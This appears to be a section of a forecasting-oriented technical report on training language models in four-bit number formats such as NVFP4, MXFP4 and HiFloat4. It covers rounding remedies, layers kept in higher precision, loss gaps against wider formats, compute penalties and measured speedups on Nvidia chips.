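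Nvidia addresses this with two-dimensional scaling, which gives each square of 16 × 16 weights one shared scale. Every weight then rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. In the example, the weight becomes zero in both passes. Its rounding is no more accurate, but the gradients now match the model used in the forward pass. The researchers argue that weights can tolerate coarse scaling because they can adapt to the available FP4 values during training. Activations and gradients keep blocks of 16 because tests showed that mismatched activations did much less harm than mismatched weights.

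The recipe also uses the Hadamard transform only in the third multiplication, which doesn't involve the weights. Using it in the other two would mean transforming the weights, and they would again round differently in each direction.

The drawback of two-dimensional scaling is that one outlier affects 255 other weights. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on random, normally distributed numbers. The mean squared rounding error was 0.0090 with blocks of 16 and 0.0124 with squares of 256.

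Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a related problem. As that model trained, a growing share of its weight gradients were exactly zero, reaching 7% of all parameters by the end. Within some experts, whole rows or columns of weights were also shrinking toward zero. To find the cause, Nvidia trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, in both BF16 and NVFP4. The NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients, and the count returned to normal after a switch back to BF16. Nvidia traced many of the zeros to squares that contained both large and small weights, where the small weights and the gradients that depended on them rounded to zero. Super still finished training without diverging, so the problem was tolerable at that scale.

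### Rounding gradients without bias

Rounding to the nearest value keeps each error as small as possible, but the same error can repeat and add up. In the block with scale 0.15, a gradient of 0.40 always becomes 0.45. If that gradient occurs in 1,000 steps, the rounded gradients add up to 450 instead of 400. A gradient of 0.03 always becomes zero, so it never changes its weight.

Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. The gradient of 0.40 lies two-thirds of the way from 0.30 to 0.45, so it becomes 0.45 with probability 2/3 and 0.30 with probability 1/3. The average is 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.40, and over 1,000 steps the rounded gradients add up to about 400. The gradient of 0.03 becomes 0.075 in 40% of steps and zero in the rest, which averages 0.03.

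However, stochastic rounding makes individual errors larger on average. For the 0.40, the mean squared error is 0.0025 with nearest rounding and 0.005 with stochastic rounding. Gradients still benefit because the optimizer combines them over many steps, and random errors largely cancel. The model uses weights and activations in the forward pass without such averaging. When Nvidia's researchers applied stochastic rounding to either, the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged. The recipe therefore rounds gradients stochastically and everything else to the nearest value. Blackwell chips have instructions for both kinds of rounding.

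### Layers that stay in higher precision

Even with the other remedies, some layers need more than four bits. In tests on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the final layers were the most sensitive. Training was stable when the last four layers stayed in BF16, but not when only the first four did. The final layers also had larger rounding errors in their weight gradients. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends keeping about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly at the end. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept the first two and last eight of 62 layers in higher precision.

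Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra keep more kinds of layer in wider formats. Some of these, such as the layers that predict several tokens ahead, are additions to the design. Others belong to the attention layers and the Mamba layers, which the 12-billion-parameter model also had. Mamba layers carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other, and they replace most of the attention layers in all three models. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists the format of each part of the model and the reason for it:

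| Part of the model | Format | Nvidia's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most linear layers | NVFP4 | – |
| Final 15% of the network | BF16 | Stability in large models |
| Linear layers within attention | BF16 | The model has few attention layers, so their accuracy matters |
| Output step of Mamba layers | MXFP8 | Too many values round to zero in NVFP4 |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | To preserve this ability |
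| Steps that compress tokens for the experts and expand the results | BF16 | Almost no effect on speed |
| Embeddings | BF16 | – |

MXFP8 is an 8-bit format with a shared scale for each block of 32 values. Nvidia found that up to 40% of the values in the Mamba output step in Nano became zero in NVFP4.

Nvidia's recipe for the JAX framework is more cautious and applies NVFP4 only to the feed-forward layers, the large linear layers between the attention layers. Attention uses an exponential function to turn its scores into shares, so a small rounding error can grow. An error of +0.5 in one score, for example, multiplies that token's share by about 1.65 before the shares are rescaled to add up to one. Feed-forward layers account for most of the FLOP, so this recipe still gets most of the benefit.

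It's unclear whether better remedies could make these exceptions unnecessary. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting its first or last layers. But in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, and the model diverged after about 300 billion tokens despite a stronger recipe than Nvidia's original one. The difference may be that Dory's design rescales the numbers after every layer, which may keep them within a range that FP4 can handle. Neither study tested this, so a forecaster should assume that a large run of ordinary design will keep some layers in a wider format.

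The choice of wider format matters more on newer chips. If 15% of the operations stay in BF16, the gain in peak speed over an all-BF16 run falls from 4x to about 2.8x on a GB200, and from 8.75x to about 4x on Rubin. Keeping those operations in FP8 instead, which Nvidia's recipe allows, would raise the gain on Rubin to about 7.6x.

### Switching format near the end

Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate, the size of each update, falls gradually toward zero so that the model can settle. The gap between the loss in NVFP4 and the loss in wider formats tends to widen during this phase. In one experiment, Nvidia switched the 12-billion-parameter model from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens, just after this phase began, and the model's loss caught up with that of a model trained in FP8. Switching for less than the last 1% of training closed most of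 the gap but not all of it. The researchers think the updates are by then too small for the weights to adjust fully.

Most of the gap in loss came from rounding in the forward pass. Moving only that pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. The forward pass is a third of the work, so only about 6% of the run's operations used the wider format.

A late switch to higher precision may not be worthwhile for every model. During the training of Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia moved a copy to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. Its loss improved but its benchmark scores did not, so Nvidia trained the final model entirely in NVFP4. For Ultra, Nvidia used short switches only to check how much NVFP4 was reducing accuracy. It branched off copies at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared their loss with the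 main run's.

Fishman and colleagues used BF16 for the last quarter or so of Dory's main pretraining, when they also began passing text through some of the model's layers several times. The repeated passes add computation, so more than a quarter of the pretraining FLOP must have been in BF16. A run that its developer describes as "trained in NVFP4" can therefore include a large share of operations in wider number formats.

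### The October 2026 recipe

Agrusa and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from Nvidia and from the group that wrote *Quartet II*, compared the competing recipes in one training system. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model and Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, on up to 1 trillion tokens each. They then combined the parts that worked into a recipe called Mosaic NVFP4:

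| | Nvidia's 2025 recipe | Mosaic NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scales | One per 16 × 16 square | One per 16 values, rounded again for the backward pass |
| Hadamard transform | 16 values wide, in one of the two backward multiplications | 128 values wide, in both |
| Random signs | Fixed for the whole run | Drawn again throughout training |
| Rounding of gradients | Stochastic | MS-EDEN |
| Choice between two block scales (Four Over Six) | No | For weights and activations |
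| Last 15% of layers | BF16 | BF16 |

Most of the changes follow from the new way of rounding gradients. MS-EDEN, which Panferov and colleagues introduced, aims to remove bias, as stochastic rounding does, but with smaller errors. It works in four steps:

1. Apply a random Hadamard transform to the gradients, 128 at a time.
2. Round the transformed values to the nearest FP4 magnitude, which keeps each error small.
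3. For each block of 16, calculate a correction factor by dividing the sum of the squares of the values by the sum of each value times its rounded version.
4. Multiply the block's scale by this factor and store the result in FP8, using stochastic rounding.

Suppose a transformed block contains the values 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30 and is otherwise zero. Nearest rounding gives 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30. The squares of the original values sum to 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 1.06, and the products of the original and rounded values sum to 0.81 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 1.08, so the correction factor is 1.06 / 1.08 ≈ 0.98. Rounding made the block slightly too large, and the correction shrinks the scale from 0.15 to 0.147. Because the transform uses new random signs throughout training, the remaining errors point in different directions over time and tend to cancel.

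The correction factors lie between about 0.94 and 1.06, but neighbouring FP8 numbers can differ by more than 6%. Storing the nearest one would often lose the correction, so the recipe rounds the scale stochastically. The randomness then affects one scale per block instead of all 16 values, and the scale is in FP8, which has much finer steps than FP4. On normally distributed numbers, the mean squared error was 0.0235 for stochastic rounding of every value, 0.0094 for MS-EDEN and 0.0090 for nearest rounding. MS-EDEN therefore removes the bias with almost no loss of accuracy, while rounding every value stochastically multiplies the error by about 2.6.

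For the Hadamard transforms to cancel, both inputs to a multiplication need the same transform, and in one of the backward multiplications one input is the weights. Mosaic therefore cannot use Nvidia's 16 × 16 squares. It uses blocks of 16 for the forward pass, then transforms those rounded weights and rounds them again for the backward pass. The two versions no longer match exactly, but they stay close because one comes from the other. The finer scales also make the forward pass more accurate.

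Four Over Six addresses the wide gap between 4 and 6 in FP4. For each block it tries two scales, one that puts the largest value at 6 and one that puts it at 4, and keeps whichever gives the smaller total error. In a block of 0.90, 0.72, 0.40 and 0.30, the usual scale of 0.15 puts 0.72 in the gap, and it is rounded to 0.60. A scale of 0.225 puts the largest value at 4, and 0.72 becomes 0.675. The 0.30 is slightly off, at 0.34, but the total squared error falls by about two-thirds. The method isn't suitable for gradients, because picking the better-fitting scale each time brings back bias.

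Each change improved the training loss on Nano. The largest improvement came from replacing stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN and adding Four Over Six to the backward pass. These two changes were made together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. In a further test, applying MS-EDEN to the weights and activations as well as the gradients had no clear benefit, which supports Nvidia's earlier finding that bias matters mainly in gradients.

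Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better before that. This is a good reason to distrust four-bit methods tested only in short runs, and it also limits what their own study can show. Models have trained on 20 trillion tokens or more with Nvidia's 2025 recipe, but on only 1 trillion with Mosaic. A developer planning a very large run in 2027 will probably start from the older recipe and adopt the newer parts as longer tests succeed.

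### A different format instead of more remedies

Researchers at Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, argue in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) that developers are compensating for poor formats with a growing list of remedies. Many of these run in higher precision and use up some of the time that FP4 saves. Huawei's format, HiFloat4, takes 4.5 bits per value, as NVFP4 does. In the researchers' tests, it trained without any of the usual remedies and ended with a lower loss than NVFP4, which couldn't train without its tensor scale.

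The argument is plausible, since NVFP4 improved on MXFP4 by changing the block size and the scales. But Huawei, like Nvidia, has a commercial interest in its own format. Nvidia's experiments are also a reason for caution, because random signs made no difference at 1.2 billion parameters but helped at 12 billion. Someone would need to train a large model in HiFloat4 for many trillions of tokens before a forecaster could assume that the remedies are unnecessary.

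## Checking that four-bit training keeps the model's quality

A four-bit training run can finish without diverging and still produce a worse model. To check for this, a developer has to train the same model twice, once in FP4 and once in a wider format, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. The comparison should cover both loss, which picks up small differences, and benchmarks, which are noisier but closer to what users notice. Both runs should be about as long as a real training run, because some faults of four-bit training appear only after trillions of tokens. The developer should also repeat one of the runs, since the final loss varies even between runs with identical settings.

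Measuring the accuracy of individual multiplications takes less compute than training a model, but it can mislead. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, a report from AMD by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes three extra remedies that made individual four-bit multiplications more accurate, none of which improved the trained model.

### Nvidia's test of September 2025

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* comes closest to a fair test. It compares the same 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and in FP8. Each run took about 7.2e23 FLOP by the model formula.

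For the first 8 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant, the NVFP4 model's loss on held-out text was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. As the learning rate fell over the last 2 trillion tokens, the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5%.

The researchers then ran both finished models through 14 benchmarks, doing the arithmetic in BF16 for both:

| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference |
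|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 | −0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, harder | 62.62 | 62.58 | −0.04 |
| AGIEval | School and professional exams | 67.01 | 70.31 | +3.30 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 | +3.19 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 | −1.84 |
| Global MMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 74.00 | 74.94 | +0.94 |
| MGSM | Mathematics, many languages | 81.87 | 85.53 | +3.66 |
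| HumanEval+ | Programming | 59.93 | 57.43 | −2.50 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 59.11 | 55.91 | −3.20 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 91.81 | 91.81 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 83.83 | 83.09 | −0.74 |
| OpenBookQA | Common sense | 47.60 | 47.40 | −0.20 |
| PIQA | Common sense | 82.64 | 82.70 | +0.06 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 80.58 | 78.77 | −1.81 |

Nvidia's abstract quotes the MMLU-Pro scores, which have the smallest difference in the table apart from the tie. The whole table also supports the conclusion that four-bit training keeps the model's quality. The NVFP4 model scored higher on five benchmarks and lower on eight, and the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. Both programming scores fell by about three points. Nvidia suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score dropped at the last checkpoint.

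The test has two weaknesses. The twin ran in FP8, so the gap to BF16 could be somewhat larger. Nvidia also trained only one model in each format, so the results don't show how much two runs in the same format would have differed.

The loss rose in every test that removed a single remedy. When the researchers kept only the last four blocks in the higher-precision BF16 format instead of ten, the loss got worse but training stayed stable, so they concluded that more of the model could safely have run in FP4.

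### The comparison of October 2026

Agrusa and colleagues measured their gaps against BF16 and trained Nvidia's 2025 recipe three times to find out how much identical runs differ. For their dense 8-billion-parameter model and Nemotron 3 Nano, the table gives the gap in training loss after 1 trillion tokens, with the last 15% of the layers in BF16:

| Model | Nvidia's 2025 recipe | Mosaic NVFP4 | Difference between identical runs |
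|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion | about 1.4% | under 1.2% | about 0.03% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | about 1.2% | under 0.81% | about 0.06% |

The newer recipe's improvement is at least six times the difference between identical runs, so it is almost certainly real. The gap to BF16 is also real, at more than ten times that difference. As in the 12-billion-parameter test, the gap widened under both recipes as the learning rate fell.

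The benchmark scores are much less precise than the losses. When the researchers trained the dense model three times with the same recipe, its MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 9.8%, or about 3 points on a score near 30. The average programming scores varied by 5.6% for the dense model and 6.8% for Nano. The programming gap in Nvidia's 2025 test was 4.8%, smaller than either, so noise could explain it. The noise also makes equal benchmark scores weak evidence of equal quality. Only two of the twelve comparisons between the two recipes differed by more than the noise, both in favour of Mosaic, even though one recipe clearly had the lower loss. The study doesn't report benchmark scores for the BF16 models, so only the loss figures compare FP4 with a wider format.

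The early ranking of the recipes failed to hold up, and so did a finding from small models. In earlier work by the *Quartet II* group, small models trained well with every layer in NVFP4, but the 8-billion-parameter model needed its BF16 layers to avoid diverging. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that four bits can't represent some of the numbers in those layers well enough, however carefully the software rounds them. Different ways of handling rounding errors in the backward pass gave slightly different results when every layer was in NVFP4, but not when the last 15% of the layers were in BF16.

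### Evidence from Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

Nvidia pretrained two larger models with real four-bit arithmetic, Nemotron 3 Super (12 billion active parameters, 25 trillion tokens) and Ultra. Neither has an otherwise identical counterpart trained in a wider number format.

Both score well for open models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the pretrained model scored 79.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 63–69% for four rival models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and Zhipu. This shows that four-bit pretraining can produce a strong model. It doesn't show what the model would have scored in BF16, because the rivals used different data and designs. Nvidia also added synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks. In a test on another Nemotron model, that data raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%.

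The best evidence on Ultra's accuracy comes from the three BF16 copies that Nvidia split off during the run. The table gives the amount by which the NVFP4 model's training loss exceeded the copy's:

| Copy split off after | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

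Nvidia points out that these gaps are smaller than the ones it measured on smaller models, but the methods differ. Each copy had already been through trillions of tokens of four-bit training and had only 74 billion tokens to recover, and the first two gaps were still slightly higher at the end than at the start. All three copies also date from before the final fall in the learning rate, when the gap usually widens. The gap between Ultra and the same model trained entirely in BF16 is therefore probably larger than 0.3%.

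The 0.03% gap is the least informative result, although it looks like the best. At around 16 trillion tokens, Ultra's training diverged for the second time, and the BF16 copy diverged in much the same way. The gap shrank because both models were getting worse together.

The first divergence came at about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, Nvidia had started adding up gradients for the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32. The layers that predict several tokens ahead contribute only small amounts to that sum, and BF16 rounded those amounts away. Returning to FP32 solved the problem.

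Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence. It prevented the divergence by restarting from a checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early, and it cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. Since the BF16 copy also diverged, four-bit arithmetic at that moment wasn't the cause. But the copy started from a model that had trained in NVFP4 for 16 trillion tokens, and the problem had been developing for much of that time. Values in Ultra's early layers began to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion, which had not happened with Nano or Super. Earlier four-bit training may have contributed, and only a BF16 run from the beginning could show whether it did.

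Nvidia's tests on Nano raise a concern about very long four-bit runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that after 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4, Nano had about as many zero weight gradients as the BF16 version had after 10 trillion or more. If four-bit training makes a run reach its late stages sooner, tests of 1 trillion tokens will miss problems that would appear in a frontier run.

### Tests by other chip makers

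Huawei and AMD have both tested four-bit training on their own chips by simulating the arithmetic. Huawei's *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* compares three formats on two dense models and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters. It reports a loss gap to full precision of 2.00% for NVFP4 with its tensor scale, 1.79% for MXFP4 with three remedies, and 1.55% for Huawei's HiFloat4 without any remedies. Adding a Hadamard transform brought HiFloat4 within about 1% of full precision.

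Huawei's researchers left out two parts of Nvidia's recipe, two-dimensional scaling and the layers in higher precision, which puts NVFP4 at a disadvantage in the comparison. The 2.00% gap they found is still close to the 1.4–1.5% that Nvidia gets with the full recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model. Huawei competes with Nvidia and had an incentive to show that NVFP4 fails, so its result is useful support for Nvidia's figures.

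AMD's result comes from a much shorter run. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts design published by OpenAI, from scratch in MXFP4 on a small task from MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests. Weights near the boundary between two FP4 values can flip back and forth when the master copy changes only slightly. To counter this, their software finds these weights every 200 steps and resets the master copy to the rounded value.

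| | Validation loss after 16,128 steps | Gap to BF16 | Extra steps to reach a loss of 3.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.3283 | – | – |
| MXFP4 without the new remedy | 3.3418 | 0.41% | 20% |
| MXFP4 with the new remedy | 3.3350 | 0.20% | 5% |

At 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, 16,128 steps come to only 2.1 billion tokens, about 1/5,000 as many as in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run. The 5% figure is also imprecise because AMD measured the loss only every 768 steps. The percentages are consistent with a BF16 run that reached the target at the 20th measurement and MXFP4 runs that reached it at the 21st and the 24th. If so, 5% was the smallest penalty the test could detect, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%.

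### Lower precision as a smaller model

The first systematic attempt to predict these gaps came before chips could run FP4. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They proposed that lower precision acts like a cut in the number of parameters. They started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, and replaced N with a smaller "effective" number:

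**loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E**

**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))**

A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted to the data, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. P is the number of bits, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The researchers found that weights, activations and the stored values used by attention each have their own γ, and their three factors multiply.

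Suppose γ is 2 for all three, a value invented to make the arithmetic easy. In four bits, each factor is 1 − e^(−2) = 0.86, and together they give 0.65, so a model with a trillion parameters learns like one with 650 billion. The developer could compensate by training a model with 1.55 trillion parameters, which takes 55% more FLOP. On a chip that runs FP4 four times as fast as BF16, the larger model would still finish in 39% of the time the original would take in BF16. This is why Kumar and colleagues suggested that training larger models in lower precision might be the best use of compute, although they doubted that going below four bits would be worthwhile.

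They also studied rounding a finished BF16 model to fewer bits, as developers do to serve customers more cheaply. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter. For small models trained on very large datasets, it grew so fast that extra training data made the rounded model worse.

Low-precision training has a related problem. In the formula, the extra loss from missing parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data, but each additional token helps less as the dataset grows. So the more tokens per parameter a model already has, the larger the percentage increase in tokens a developer needs to make up for that loss.

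Later results partly support the formula. It predicts that the gap stays roughly steady as training continues, and Ultra's gap was almost the same at 5 and 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia also found that most of the gap comes from rounding in the forward pass. Kumar and colleagues rounded numbers only there, so that omission seems less serious than it first did. The tokens-per-parameter problem also looks manageable at the frontier. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model saw about 830 tokens per parameter, and Ultra saw about 360 per active parameter. A frontier run would probably use between 40 and 240.

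The formula does worse on three other points:

- The number of bits isn't enough to predict the gap. NVFP4 and MXFP4 use almost the same number, but in Nvidia's test on an 8-billion-parameter model their gaps to BF16 were about 1.5% and 2.5%. Agrusa and colleagues reduced the gap by up to a third without changing the format, so γ depends on the recipe and someone has to measure it again for each new one.
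- The formula produces a smooth rise in loss, but real four-bit runs sometimes diverge.
- It has no term for the learning rate, so it can't explain why the gap widens at the end.

Agrusa and colleagues describe a later refinement in which rounding errors in the forward pass act like missing parameters and bias in the backward pass acts like missing data. However, *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a mathematical study of a much simpler kind of model, describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still "predominantly empirical". Forecasters therefore have no reliable formula for extending results from small runs to 1e27 FLOP.

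### Turning a loss gap into a compute penalty

A 1% gap in loss matters because lowering the loss by 1% at this stage of training takes a lot of compute. The compute penalty is the extra FLOP that an FP4 run needs to reach the same loss as a run in a wider format.

Nvidia's comparison of NVFP4 and MXFP4 provides an exchange rate. After 1 trillion tokens, the MXFP4 model's gap to BF16 was about one percentage point larger than the NVFP4 model's. Nvidia had to train the MXFP4 model on 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If every further point costs another 36%, the penalty for a gap of *g* percentage points is:

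**FLOP needed ÷ FLOP of the wider-format run = 1.36^*g***

For example, Nemotron 3 Nano's gap with the Mosaic recipe was about 0.8%. The formula gives 1.36^0.8 = 1.28, so the NVFP4 run needs 28% more FLOP to match a BF16 run's loss. A run of 1e27 FLOP in NVFP4 therefore reaches the same loss as a BF16 run of 1e27 ÷ 1.28 = 7.8e26 FLOP.

| Test | Gap | Compute penalty | FLOP in the wider format that give the same loss as 1e27 in FP4 |
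|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVFP4 (short BF16 copies) | 0.3% | 10% | 9.1e26 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, Mosaic NVFP4 | 0.8% | 28% | 7.8e26 |
| Dense 8-billion model, Mosaic NVFP4 | 1.2% | 45% | 6.9e26 |
| Dense 12-billion model, 2025 NVFP4 recipe (FP8 twin) | 1.5% | 59% | 6.3e26 |
| Dense 8-billion model, MXFP4 | 2.5% | 116% | 4.6e26 |

The exchange rate comes from one model and from gaps that Nvidia reports only to about the nearest half point. As a rough check, the formula predicts penalties of 6% and 13% for the two gaps in AMD's much shorter test, where AMD measured 5% and 20%. The formula also assumes that the developer closes the gap only by training on more tokens. A developer who could also enlarge the model would probably face a smaller penalty, because the 8-billion-parameter model already had 125 tokens per parameter and more data improved it slowly.

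These penalties can cancel much of the gain in speed. On a GB200, an NVFP4 run with 15% of its operations in FP8 finishes the same number of FLOP 1.74 times as fast as an FP8 run. A penalty of 59% cuts that speedup to 1.1 times, which is hardly worth the effort, and a penalty of 28% cuts it to about 1.4 times.

Developers can avoid the largest penalties by switching to a wider format near the end of training. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test, using BF16 for the last 18% of the run closed the gap completely. On a GB200, the switch would make the run about 45% longer at peak speeds, nearly as much as the penalty it removes. Switching to FP8 instead would add only about 13%, and the run would still be 1.5 times as fast as one entirely in FP8. Nvidia suggested FP8 as a possibility but tested it only on Nemotron 3 Super, where it didn't raise the benchmark scores.

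For an NVFP4 run in 2027, a penalty of about 25% is a reasonable central guess, with a range from 10% to 60%. The low end applies if Ultra's small gap is typical of large models, and the high end applies if a developer uses the 2025 recipe and doesn't switch format. The penalty is probably higher for MXFP4, which AMD's and Amazon's chips use, but AMD's new remedy may narrow the difference if it works in long runs.

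### What nobody has tested

There is little evidence at frontier size. The largest run with a complete twin, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, used about 1/1,400 of 1e27 FLOP. A BF16 twin of Ultra would have taken 10,000 GB200 packages about eight days at 40% utilization, which Nvidia could have afforded. A BF16 twin of a 1e27 run would take 100,000 packages almost four months. Developers are unlikely to spend that much on a check, so frontier labs will have to rely on short branches like Ultra's.

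Nearly all the evidence also comes from companies that sell chips. Nvidia needs NVFP4 to work because its claim that Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell depends on it. AMD and Huawei compete with Nvidia, but they also want customers to believe in four-bit training, so their agreement is less independent than it seems. Nvidia's evidence is more credible because the company published the weaker programming scores and an unexplained divergence, and trained its own best open models in NVFP4. Academics from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria co-wrote the October 2026 study, but they worked with Nvidia's staff. A frontier lab with no chips to sell could provide better evidence by publishing its own comparison.

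Reinforcement learning (RL) is the largest gap in the evidence for forecasting. Nvidia's 2025 paper leaves training after pretraining to future work, and Agrusa and colleagues don't test RL either. RL may be harder in four-bit numbers because the model learns from its own attempts, so rounding errors could affect both the attempts and the updates computed from them. A cautious developer could use FP4 only for the forward passes that generate the attempts and score them with the reference model. In GRPO, those passes take 4 of the 10 FLOP per active parameter per token. If RL takes half of a run's FLOP, at most 70% of the run's FLOP would then be in FP4, and less once you count the pretraining layers that stay in a wider format. On a GB200, the run's peak speed would be at most about 2.1 times that of an all-BF16 run, instead of 4 times.

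## Measuring the speed a real run reaches

A chip spends only part of each training step multiplying matrices. For the rest of the step it does other arithmetic, reads and writes memory, or waits for other chips. FP4 circuits speed up only the matrix multiplications, so doubling a chip's peak throughput doesn't double its training speed.

### The speed-up formula

The gain depends on *f*, the share of the old step time that the faster circuits affect, and *s*, the factor by which that part speeds up:

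**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds in FP8, and the chip spends 70 of them on multiplications that it could do twice as fast in FP4. Then *f* is 0.7 and *s* is 2. In FP4 the multiplications take 35 milliseconds and the other work still takes 30, so the step takes 65 milliseconds and the speed-up is 1.54x. Even if the multiplications took no time at all, the other 30 milliseconds would limit the speed-up to 3.3x.

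Those 30 milliseconds include scoring tokens in attention, the normalization steps between layers and the optimizer's updates in FP32. They also include memory traffic and communication between chips, which have to add up their gradients and pass activations to each other. NVFP4 adds work too, because the chip has to find the scales and convert the numbers. The formula leaves this out, so it gives an upper limit.

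We can also solve the formula for *f* using a measured gain. In its MLPerf entry of November 2025, Nvidia moved part of the attention arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from BF16 to FP8. Attention ran up to 1.3 times as fast, but the whole step ran only 5% faster, which implies that attention took about a fifth of the step time.

### Tests on the same chip

The cleanest measurements change the number format and nothing else. Nvidia compared NVFP4 with FP8 in MaxText, an open training library, using the same model, batch size and chips each time. A separate Nvidia test compared NVFP4 with BF16 on a single GB300. The utilization figures below divide the measured speed by the chip's peak in the named format:

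| Model and chips | Wider format | Rise in peak | Measured speed-up | Utilization in the wider format | Utilization in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 4 GB200s | FP8 | 2x | 1.35x | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 GB300s | FP8 | 3x | 1.31x | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128 GB200s | FP8 | 2x | 1.44x | 31% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128 GB300s | FP8 | 3x | 1.73x | 42% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 GB300 | BF16 | 6x | 1.68x | 56% | 16% |

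The large model gains more because its matrices are bigger, so multiplying them takes up more of the step. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the formula gives similar values of *f*, 61% on the GB200 and 63% on the GB300. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gives 52% and 36%, although *f* should have risen because the GB300 handles the rest of the step faster. The most likely explanation is that converting numbers to NVFP4 takes up a noticeable share of the small model's step.

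The FP8 runs also show that peak throughput alone doesn't determine training speed. The GB300 and GB200 have the same FP8 peak, but the GB300 trained the large model 1.35 times as fast. The GB300 has more memory and computes attention's exponential function twice as fast.

These tests used Nvidia's cautious JAX recipe, which keeps the attention layers out of NVFP4. Running those layers in NVFP4 too would raise *f*, but with more risk to the model's quality.

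The BF16 row comes from Nvidia's *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge*, a guide to one of its own training libraries. Nvidia advertises about twice the throughput of BF16, but the measurement in the guide was 1.68x. Memory use fell by only 6%, from 221.6 to 207.8 gigabytes, as expected when the master weights stay in a wide format.

All these tests were short and easy. The BF16 comparison ran for 50 steps on random tokens. The published MaxText settings also specify 50 steps and synthetic data, and they turn off checkpointing (saving copies of the model so that a run can restart after a failure).

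Nvidia's largest speedup figure is for a GB300 in NVFP4, which has 7 times the throughput of Hopper, the H100's generation, in FP8. Like the 7.5x gain in peak speed, this figure reflects changes in both chip and format, and it covers only matrix multiplication. Complete training speeds up much less. In the November 2025 MLPerf round, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B three times as fast on 2,560 Blackwell chips, mostly in NVFP4, as on the same number of Hopper chips, though the Blackwell chips' peak speed was about 5 times as high.

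### What lies behind Nvidia's 1.9x

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. A four-bit run that learns less from each token needs more steps to reach that quality, so its time already includes part of the compute penalty.

In the same round, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes on 512 GB300s using NVFP4. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s had managed using FP8 in the previous round. The number format, the chip and the software all changed between the two entries, and Nvidia kept the last few steps of the newer run in FP8.

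Other results can be used to split the 1.9x gain roughly. In runs on about 2,500 chips, Blackwell chips of the GB200's generation each became 42% faster between the two rounds, due to NVFP4 and better software combined. Dividing 1.9 by 1.42 leaves about 1.34x for the newer chip, including its faster FP4 circuits and faster network.

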